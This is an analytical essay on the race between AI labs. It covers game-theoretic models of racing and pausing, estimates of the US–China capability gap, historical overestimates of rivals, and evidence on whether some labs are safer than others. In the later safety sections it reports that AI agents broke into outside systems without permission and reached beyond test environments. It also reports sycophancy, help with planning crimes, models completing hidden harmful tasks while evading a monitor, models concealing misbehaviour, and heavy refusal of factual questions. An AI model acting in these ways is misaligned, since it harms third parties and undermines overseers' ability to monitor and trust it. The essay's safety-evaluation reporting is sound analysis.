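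Amodei seems to hold a darker view of some rivals. He told CNN in September that if the industry goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology" and the chance of things going wrong will be very high, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026). In the calculation, that belief corresponds to a high r. If r is 0.50, racing scores 0.650 and holding scores 0.630, but a joint slowdown that halves the risks scores 0.785. In the same interview, quoted more fully in DNA India's *Can AI threaten human survival?*, he objected to treating the risk as one roll of the dice, because it depends on which path the industry takes. The calculation is consistent with that, since the lab's risk changes with what both labs do.

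Anthropic's "race to the top" is the claim that a leading lab can lower r by setting an example. If this lowers the rival's risk from 0.20 to 0.15, holding scores 0.819 instead of 0.792. But critics say a leading lab also speeds up everyone else. If the extra speed adds about 3 percentage points to each lab's risk, it cancels the whole benefit.

Yielding does worse than holding in this example. It cuts the rival's risk by a quarter, because the rival can take its time, but the lab gives up a 40 percent chance of building AGI first at half the rival's original risk. Yielding would beat holding if it brought r below 0.12, or if the lab cared little enough about who wins. If w falls to 0.02, yielding narrowly beats holding, by 0.833 to 0.830.

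The case for yielding is much stronger for a lab that is losing. With w back at 0.1, yielding beats holding if the lab's chance of being first is below one in four. *Pause from Behind* calls this "losing heroically", meaning that a lab that can't win might as well lose to a safer winner. The argument works only if the leader can see that the laggard has stopped, and then uses the time for safety. It also fails if second place is valuable, for instance because a second AGI would help people defend themselves against the first, or if the laggard thinks the leader's victory would be worse than a disaster.

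### Two careful labs that race each other

Now suppose the two labs are equally advanced and equally careful. Each has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster at its ordinary pace, and knows this, but believes the other's chance is 40 percent. As before, w is 0.1, and racing adds 15 percentage points to a lab's chance of being first and 5 points to both labs' risks of causing a disaster.

Each lab scores holding at 0.720 and racing at 0.726, so each races. Neither gains on the other, because both have sped up, and the real chance of disaster doubles from 10 to 20 percent. Stopping now looks worse to each lab than carrying on (0.619 against 0.625). Each can also point to the other's haste as proof that its rival was careless all along.

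If the labs had known how safe the other really was, they would have scored holding at 0.855 and racing at 0.820, and neither would have raced. An accurate estimate of each other's safety would therefore be enough to prevent the race, without either lab becoming less selfish or more afraid of disaster. Racing's advantage under their mistaken beliefs is small in this example, but it grows if each lab thinks even worse of the other.

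A lab is prone to this mistake. Its staff see their own precautions every day but hear about a rival's mostly when something goes wrong, and some staff left the rival because they distrusted it. A low opinion of the rival also gives them a justification for the work they want to do.

### The beliefs that decide it

Five questions separate the four positions:

1. How much worse would a rival's safe AGI be than the lab's own?
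2. How much more likely is the rival to cause a disaster?
3. How much does racing improve the lab's chance of being first?
4. How much danger does haste add, to the lab's own system and to the rival's?
5. How will the rival respond to the lab's choice?

Someone who favours racing has to think that losing would be terrible or the rival is very dangerous, and that going faster would greatly improve the lab's position in the race while adding little risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the last claim. Someone who wants the lab to lead carefully can accept that haste is dangerous, but has to believe that the lab can keep up without much haste and that rivals will copy its precautions. Someone who favours yielding has to think that the rival is nearly as good as the lab, likely to win anyway and willing to use the extra time well.

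A supporter of a joint slowdown can be unsure about most of this. If extra time makes every lab much safer, it is worth having no matter which lab wins, but only if the other labs slow down too.

### What the calculation leaves out

The lab in the example chooses once, but real labs choose again every few months, after seeing what their models and their rivals have done, and by waiting they may learn which of their estimates were wrong. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, and find that low risk leads to racing and high risk to restraint. The race also may not end with the first AGI. If the loser carries on and builds a dangerous system a month later, the winner's caution won't have protected anyone unless the winner can stop it.

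With more than two labs, r becomes an average across the rivals, weighted by each one's chance of being first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical market size, competition pushes firms to race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

The calculation leaves out partial disasters such as the Hugging Face break-in, which made the labs more willing to slow down. If racing causes several partial disasters before a total one, it may be somewhat less dangerous than the calculation suggests. But a lab would be unwise to count on getting those warnings first.

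Finally, the calculation assumes that the labs can choose freely and that the winner can keep what it has built. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over any serious AGI project. If it would take over whichever American lab reached AGI first, Anthropic would care much less whether OpenAI won, and w between them would be close to zero. The two companies would then be taking extra risks mainly to decide which of them hands AGI to the government.

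## Who is ahead, and whether knowing it makes the race safer

A lab's chance of being first depends on how far ahead it is, which it has to estimate without seeing most of its rivals' work. Freedom Bunker reports that in November Amodei estimated that the top American labs are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is seldom more than six to 12 months. He can see Anthropic's unreleased models but nobody else's. He also used the gap between American labs to argue that a six-week delay was "very substantial", so he had a reason to make that gap sound small. But outside measurements are mostly consistent with his estimate for China.

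### How far behind Chinese labs are

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of AI models' ability. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Those figures run to December 2025, but most estimates from 2026 fall in the same range. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7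 months behind on cyber* compared the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Zhipu, with closed models and found a gap of six to seven months in hacking skills.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks Chinese labs may be unintentionally tailoring their models to the public tests, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The private figure is probably the better guide, since a lab can't train on questions it has never seen.

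Stanford University's 2026 AI Index came to a very different conclusion, that the gap had "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* adds that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But how much time that lead represents depends on how fast scores rise. If the best score on a test rises by 5 percent a year, a lead of 2.7 percent equals more than six months of progress.

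The gap may have grown since the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could reach nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad and American labs have improved their defences against distillation. On an index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The firm had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models, so part of the apparent growth in the gap comes from the new tests.

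### What a release date hides

Epoch AI dates a model by its release, which can hide much of a lab's lead. Suppose lab A finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while lab B finishes an equally good one in June and releases it in July. The releases are two months apart, but A is five months ahead.

American labs often hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the measured American lead, making it about nine months. The two months are one analyst's estimate, but it is probably right to adjust the lead upward.

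An error of two months could change whether Anthropic or OpenAI is in front, though it makes little difference to the comparison with China. The public record doesn't show who is ahead, because several labs can plausibly say they lead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about a month that autumn and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic, Google or OpenAI could also have something better that it hasn't shown anyone.

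Anthropic's decision to withhold some of its advanced models will make its position even harder to judge. A rival that looks only at Anthropic's products may conclude that the company has slowed more than it has, or may fear a secret model that doesn't exist.

### Counting chips

Large data centres are harder to hide than models, and computing power is a good guide to who can keep up. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

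Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI's researchers measured its cooling equipment in satellite photographs, worked out how much heat it could remove, and used this to estimate the site's electricity supply and number of chips, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the total at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. That is 7 percent of the present capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

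China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips and too little of the fast memory they need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028, so its total advantage in computing power falls only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. The gap in computing power between the two countries is much smaller, because Chinese labs also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips.

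Nobody knows how many AI chips China can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April that it could use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. One writer counted the supply of chips, and another worked backwards from what Chinese models need. They got nearly the same number, but were confident only that the figure was right to within a factor of ten.

The Institute for Progress, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead. The think tank estimates that Chinese labs recover half of this lead through distillation. ChinaTalk calls the wider process "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. Followers can also buy older training data cheaply and use methods that others have already shown to work. Anthropic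 says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the gap should widen towards 13 months.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The figures support this view, at least for precautions that cause a delay of a few months. But they don't show how much time one American lab can safely lose to another.

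### A race in which safety costs speed

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that labs would behave more safely if they knew how far along each of them was.

Each lab in the model has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is c − s, and the lab with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Labs value the outcomes on the same scale as in the last section, but enmity is now written e instead of w, so a rival's success is worth 1 − e.

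Chance sets each lab's capability somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. If µ is large, capability decides the race and cutting corners helps little. If µ is 1.5, a lab with the maximum capability of 1.5 can take every precaution and still beat a reckless lab whose capability is below 0.5.

Suppose first that every lab knows every lab's capability, which the paper calls public information. The leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second lab has to cut its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI would then be safe with probability s − d, so that is what overtaking is worth. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second lab therefore stays behind if

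s − d ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't tempt the second lab to overtake it. This equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses safety of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows safety of 0.6. The threat of being overtaken therefore determines how dangerous the winner's AI is, even though the second lab never builds one.

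If no lab knows anyone's capability, including its own, a lab that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e. But the lab would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of labs, and in that case the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), again with a maximum of 1. For two labs with µ at 1.5 and enmity at 1, safety is 0.75.

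In the third case, private information, each lab knows its own capability but not its rival's. With two labs, each chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), capped at 1, so more capable labs are more careful.

The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the paper's formulas.

| Labs | Enmity (e) | Range (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
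| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when labs know nothing about who is ahead. A lab that knows the size of the gap knows exactly how much safety it must give up to win. Without that knowledge, giving up safety would make it only slightly more likely to win.

### Why the order flips

With two labs and µ at 1.5, public information is slightly more dangerous than private when enmity is 1, but slightly safer when enmity is 0.5. This is because halving enmity doubles the safety that a given lead allows under public information, but under private information raises it by only a third, from c/2 to c/1.5.

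Lower enmity helps less when capabilities are private information, because it also brings the labs' scores closer together. A lab's score is its capability, c, minus its safety, which comes to c/2 when enmity is 1 and c/3 when enmity is 0.5. When scores are closer together, a small cut in safety raises a lab's chance of winning by more. So although each lab minds losing less, it is still tempted to cut safety.

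The share of completely safe races shows the same thing. Under public information, the leader takes every precaution once its lead reaches e, the level of enmity. Two random labs are that far apart 44 percent of the time when enmity is 0.5 and 11 percent of the time when it is 1. Under private information, a lab takes every precaution only if its capability reaches 1 + e, which is 1.5 at the lower enmity and 2 at the higher. When µ is 1.5, practically no lab reaches either level.

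If µ rises to 3, private information is again safer than public information. Under private information, the winner takes a risk only if both labs are weak, with capabilities below 1.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Under public information, even two highly capable labs endanger everyone if their capabilities are close.

### How much of this applies to real labs

The no-information case probably doesn't describe the labs of 2026. Armstrong and colleagues defended it because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. A lab that measures each month how much faster its research is going has a much better idea of the difficulty. The realistic choice is between private and public information, and in the two-lab example with µ at 1.5, the risk differs by only two or three percentage points between them. Halving enmity cuts the risk by 17 points or more. So if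 the model is roughly right, how much Anthropic and OpenAI would each mind the other winning matters more than whether Anthropic knows OpenAI's exact position.

The model also covers only information about capability. An embedded evaluator who confirms that a rival has waited 90 days provides information about the rival's safety, which labs need to keep an agreement. The paper suggests that labs might agree to be safer than they would be in a race, and warns that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust this requires.

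The labs in the model also have accurate expectations. They may not know a rival's capability, but they know the range it comes from, and they never wrongly convince themselves that the rival is far ahead, as real labs do. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6. It could choose safety of 0.6, but if it thinks its lead is only 0.1, it will choose 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 90 percent even though its rival has done nothing.

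The opposite mistake, overestimating the lead, is less dangerous here. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 but thinks it is ahead by 0.6, it will choose safety of 0.6, and a rival that knows the truth will overtake it with safety of just under 0.4. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster is about 60 percent, compared with 80 percent if it had judged its lead correctly. A lab thinking only about winning will fear overestimating its lead much more than underestimating it.

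### How large a lead makes it safe to pause

The 2026 paper *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* analyzes when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence over a race. Its two players are countries, but two labs could face the same choice. In the model, each player either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of disaster if that player wins. A player that pauses can still finish first, so the "moratorium" is closer to slowing down for safety than to stopping.

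A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. A disaster brings a loss of C, which can be greater than 1, whereas in the 2013 model nothing was worse than an enemy's victory at maximum enmity. The last quantity, σ, is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and more of it improves the laggard's chances. If both players make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−lead/σ)).

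A player whose rival is pausing will also pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1,

where P is the rival's chance of winning when both pause. The leader's rival has a low chance of winning, so the leader will pause even if it thinks a disaster would be fairly cheap. The laggard needs to be much more afraid.

For example, if the lead is 0.2, σ is 0.1, W is 1 and C is 3, the laggard wins 12 percent of the time when both pause, so pausing is worth 0.12 to it. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises to 38 percent. Each of those wins is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40 on average, so racing is worth 0.15 and the laggard races. If W is 0.7 instead, coming second is worth 0.3. Pausing is then worth 0.38 to the laggard and racing 0.34, so it pauses.

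The next table keeps C at 3 and changes the other numbers.

| Lead | Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Both pause |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | Both pause |

If C were only 1, the two equal players in the first row would race no matter how much they trusted each other. The paper calls that case "Preemption". It calls the second row "Subversion" because the leader's caution gives the laggard an opportunity.

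Widening the lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Lowering the winner's advantage makes both more willing. According to the paper, this agrees with Armstrong and colleagues and with a 2024 model of international technology races by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager.

Anthropic and OpenAI look like the players in the first row. If so, each would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, and inspections could create that trust. An American lab and DeepSeek look more like the players in the second row. A Chinese lab that expects to lose everything by coming second would not slow down just because inspectors had shown that the Americans had slowed down. It would also have to believe that coming second was tolerable or that a disaster would be very bad.

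This comparison is loose because the model's lead has no units, so nobody can say whether seven months is 0.2 or 0.02. W is even harder to estimate, since it depends on whether an early lead compounds. The model also assumes both players know the size of the lead. The paper suggests that uncertainty about the lead would make a pause easier to sustain, as in the 2013 model, but doesn't work this out.

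### Rivals who were further behind than anyone thought

The United States has twice exaggerated a rival's progress with a dangerous technology, and the mistake affected what it built.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. The following summer Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery could lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it controlled. Many of the physicists who later worked on the American bomb were refugees who knew how good their German colleagues were. Their fear of a German bomb was reasonable but mistaken. During 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. That year the US Army took over the American project and began to spend enormous sums on it.

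The Americans took risks to move quickly. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football ground in Chicago, because a labour dispute had delayed the building meant for it outside the city. The reactor had no radiation shield and no cooling system. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, did not ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have to refuse. Nothing went wrong, but a major accident would have happened in the middle of a large city.

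The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, and evidence that Germany was nowhere near one came too late to stop it. An Allied intelligence mission found that evidence in papers it captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, left the following month, but nearly everyone else stayed. The war with Japan gave them another reason to finish, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

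The second mistake was the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. President Eisenhower doubted it, partly because of secret photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he would not reveal what they showed. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number seems to have been four.

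Kennedy's defence secretary had told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap, but the government still sped up its missile programmes, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The truth did not entirely calm the Soviets either. In October 1961 a Pentagon official gave a speech revealing how far ahead the Americans were. A year later Nikita Khrushchev was putting missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the weakness the speech had exposed.

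So better information removed a false fear in Washington and made a real one worse in Moscow. The 2013 model leaves out the first effect because its labs never start with a false fear. The second is close to what the model predicts for a laggard that can still catch up by taking risks. For AI labs, this is an argument for giving evaluators full information but being careful about what they publish. Eisenhower's secrecy shows the drawback of publishing too little, since secret evidence can't reassure people who haven't seen it.

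Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that something similar is happening with China now. Tests consistently put Chinese models months behind, but Americans keep finding other reasons to think that China is about to catch up. They point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the chips to use that power for AI. They also worry that Chinese researchers are going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025. Qian also finds that commentators mistake plans announced in Beijing for achievements.

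When Qian visited Washington, several people said that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be comfortable slowing down. Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Measuring the lead more accurately won't get anyone to slow down unless they have first decided how large a lead they need.

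## Whether some labs are safer than others, and who can tell

A lab that has worked out how far ahead it is still has to decide whether staying ahead is worth extra risk, which depends on how dangerous its rivals are. In the worked calculation, a lab that put its own chance of causing a disaster at 10 percent had reason to race only if it put its rival's chance above about 35 percent. So to have reason to race, a lab has to believe that it is several times safer than its rivals, not just somewhat safer.

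To find out whether one lab is safer than another, the same outsiders would have to give both labs' strongest models the same tests, including unreleased ones. They would also have to search both labs' records equally hard for accidents, and watch what managers do when a model fails a test a week before its launch. The published evidence falls well short of this.

### Nine companies, graded

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card that the non-profit publishes twice a year. For the July edition, its staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to June 3 and sent nine companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, and the institute averaged the grades. The experts judged each company against a fixed standard, and each decided how to weight the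 37 indicators.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
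| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 of a grade point, mostly because of governance, current harms and information sharing. Those areas matter, but current harms covers things like watermarks and users' privacy, which have little to do with whether a lab would lose control of AGI. Risk assessment and existential safety are more relevant to that question, and the two labs have the same letter grade in each. OpenAI is slightly ahead in risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a wider range of outside testers. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so nobody else can check whether the experts disagreed with one another by more than 0.38.

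The gap between the top three and xAI is much larger. The experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, or any procedure linking bad test results to release decisions. But some of the low grades reflect how little companies disclosed. xAI did not return the survey, and DeepSeek has not published a safety framework. A company that tested its models carefully but told nobody would also get a low grade. The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies say, or judge how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

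A good policy also doesn't guarantee good practice. The experts gave Meta's rules for protecting whistleblowers a reasonable score, but found that the company undermined them by enforcing an agreement not to criticise it. Labs can change their policies quickly, too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

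### Two labs test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual filters turned off. These tests are the closest thing to a direct comparison, and neither lab came out clearly ahead.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude tried to draw out bad behaviour from both companies' models in thousands of simulated conversations, and Claude also graded the results. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most of the tests. OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did worse, often helping simulated users plan crimes when their instructions encouraged it. All the models except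 o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them when they were wrong.

So OpenAI's own models differed from one another more than its best one differed from Anthropic's. A tester would have called OpenAI the safer lab after testing only o3, but the more dangerous one after testing only GPT-4.1.

The results of OpenAI's half also depended on the test. According to OpenAI (2025), Claude models were very good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best on tests for scheming. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made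 up more answers. Which behavior is safer depends on what the user would do with a wrong answer.

Both labs warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using it in about 6 percent of the conversations. Anthropic also couldn't use tests that require reading a model's private reasoning. Still, each lab published results that made its competitor look good, which makes the broad findings more believable than most of what labs publish about themselves.

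The bigger limitation is that the labs tested finished models, not each other's conduct. OpenAI made the model that did best in Anthropic's tests, but a year later the company had the industry's worst known accident.

### A lab marks its own work

Anthropic began publishing reports on the risks from its own models in October 2025. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk that Anthropic's models would take harmful actions of their own accord and contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside the report.

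A later review shows why the outside check matters. In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because other tests, including its own, showed that the model couldn't do the research. Anthropic's method could still give a wrong answer for a stronger model.

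METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report of August 2026 "overall understates" how fast the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Both weaknesses made Anthropic look safer than its evidence justified. Two cases are too few to establish a bias, but they are the kind of mistake to expect from people who want to find that their lab is safer. A lab that found it was no safer than its rivals would lose its best reason for trying to beat them.

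People can also misjudge their own work without any motive to do so. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. The slowdown seems to be out of date. In a later study of some of the same programmers, METR estimated that AI cut their time by 18 percent, though the result was also consistent with no benefit. But METR still describes programmers' own estimates as potentially "quite unreliable".

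Anthropic's staff may be making a similar mistake. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's measurements suggest that the company as a whole is progressing about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a computer to run it. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

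All this research is about speed, so it is only indirect evidence about safety. But safety should be harder to judge than speed, because a programmer can check a clock to see how long a task took, whereas a lab that overrates its model's alignment may not find out until the model does serious harm.

But Anthropic has also published several findings that reflect badly on it. Besides praising o3, it raised its own estimate of the risk from misalignment in August, from very low to low. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons had not covered some conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious item in the report. The filters were part of the ASL-3 precautions that Anthropic announced in May 2025.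 The disclosure came a month after the Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic the best grade of any company for its safety framework.

### Why openness looks bad

An outsider who reads about the missing filters will think less of Anthropic, but would not know about a similar gap at a lab that kept quiet. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but the August one slightly improved his opinion of the company. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. This is a sensible way to read such a report, as long as the lab isn't leaving out something worse.

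Outside reviewers have also looked at some labs much more than others. METR lists seven reviews and tests of Anthropic's models, reports or monitoring between October 2025 and early November 2026. It lists three for OpenAI and none devoted to Google, Meta or xAI. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* does mention a joint assessment in 2026 that also covered Google and Meta. A lab that is reviewed more will usually have more published faults, even if it is as careful as the others.

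The same problem affects the accidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with fewer safeguards than it puts on its products. That same month, Business Standard reports, Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found three cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' live systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September, and that Meta disclosed a case of a model reaching beyond its test environment. Amodei calls the incidents at other companies less severe than OpenAI's. He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right, because hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack over several days.

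OpenAI had the worst incident, but Anthropic found its first three incidents by going back through its records. Suppose lab A checks all its records and finds four break-ins, while lab B checks a tenth of its records and finds one. B has probably had about ten, but the public sees four at A and one at B. Even if both labs search equally hard, such small counts are weak evidence of which is safer. If two equally careless labs have five accidents between them, there is more than a one-in-three chance that one lab had at least four.

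Mascellino doesn't mention any such incident at Google or xAI. Their models may have behaved better, but it may also be that nobody looked or that the companies didn't disclose what they found.

### Today's models and tomorrow's

Even a perfect comparison of today's models would leave out future models, which matter most. In 2025 Anthropic gave its own and OpenAI's models an ordinary task and a secret harmful task, while a second AI tried to catch them doing the harmful one. Claude models completed the harmful task undetected much more often than OpenAI's models did. Bowman and colleagues thought this was mostly because Claude was better at using the tools in the test, and no model succeeded often enough to cause acute concern.

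A weak model can look safe because it isn't capable of doing much harm, but the lab that made it may not know how to control a stronger one. A lab whose models look more dangerous may have more capable models and be learning more from them.

Stronger models may also be harder to assess. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. If a model can tell when it is being tested and hide what it does the rest of the time, a good test result is weaker evidence that it is safe. Outsiders usually see the strongest models late, if at all. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released by early November, and it has no plans to release one of the three.

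If Anthropic's methods work better than OpenAI's on current models, that is some reason to expect them to work better on AGI. But AGI would be more capable than any current model, and both companies' methods could fail on it. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, and the experts called the industry's efforts in that domain "entirely inadequate".

### What rivals could learn about each other

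Musk has proposed that AI companies give one another early access to their models to look for security risks before release. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar in 2025, but with models that were already public.

Suppose OpenAI gave Google access to a new model a month before its launch. Google could try to jailbreak it in ways OpenAI hadn't thought of, and wouldn't have to take OpenAI's word for the test results. But Google would also learn a month early how good the model was, and might use the model's answers to train its own. Google would also have a commercial reason to exaggerate any fault that could delay the launch. Or the two companies might go easy on each other, because OpenAI would be reviewing Google's model next.

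Review before release also comes late, because a lab may already have been using the model in its own research for months. The reviewer would not see how the lab trained the model or what happened when staff raised concerns. Evaluators embedded in the lab could see all of this. Amodei wants them to verify that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. If they reported only on these things, a rival would learn much more about the lab's safety but only a little more about its position in the race, which is roughly the combination that does best in the race models.

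If each lab's evaluators used their own methods, though, the results would still be hard to compare. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test every frontier model before release. The body would put all the labs' models through the same tests, but it would still need access to the labs' internal work to judge how the labs behave between releases.

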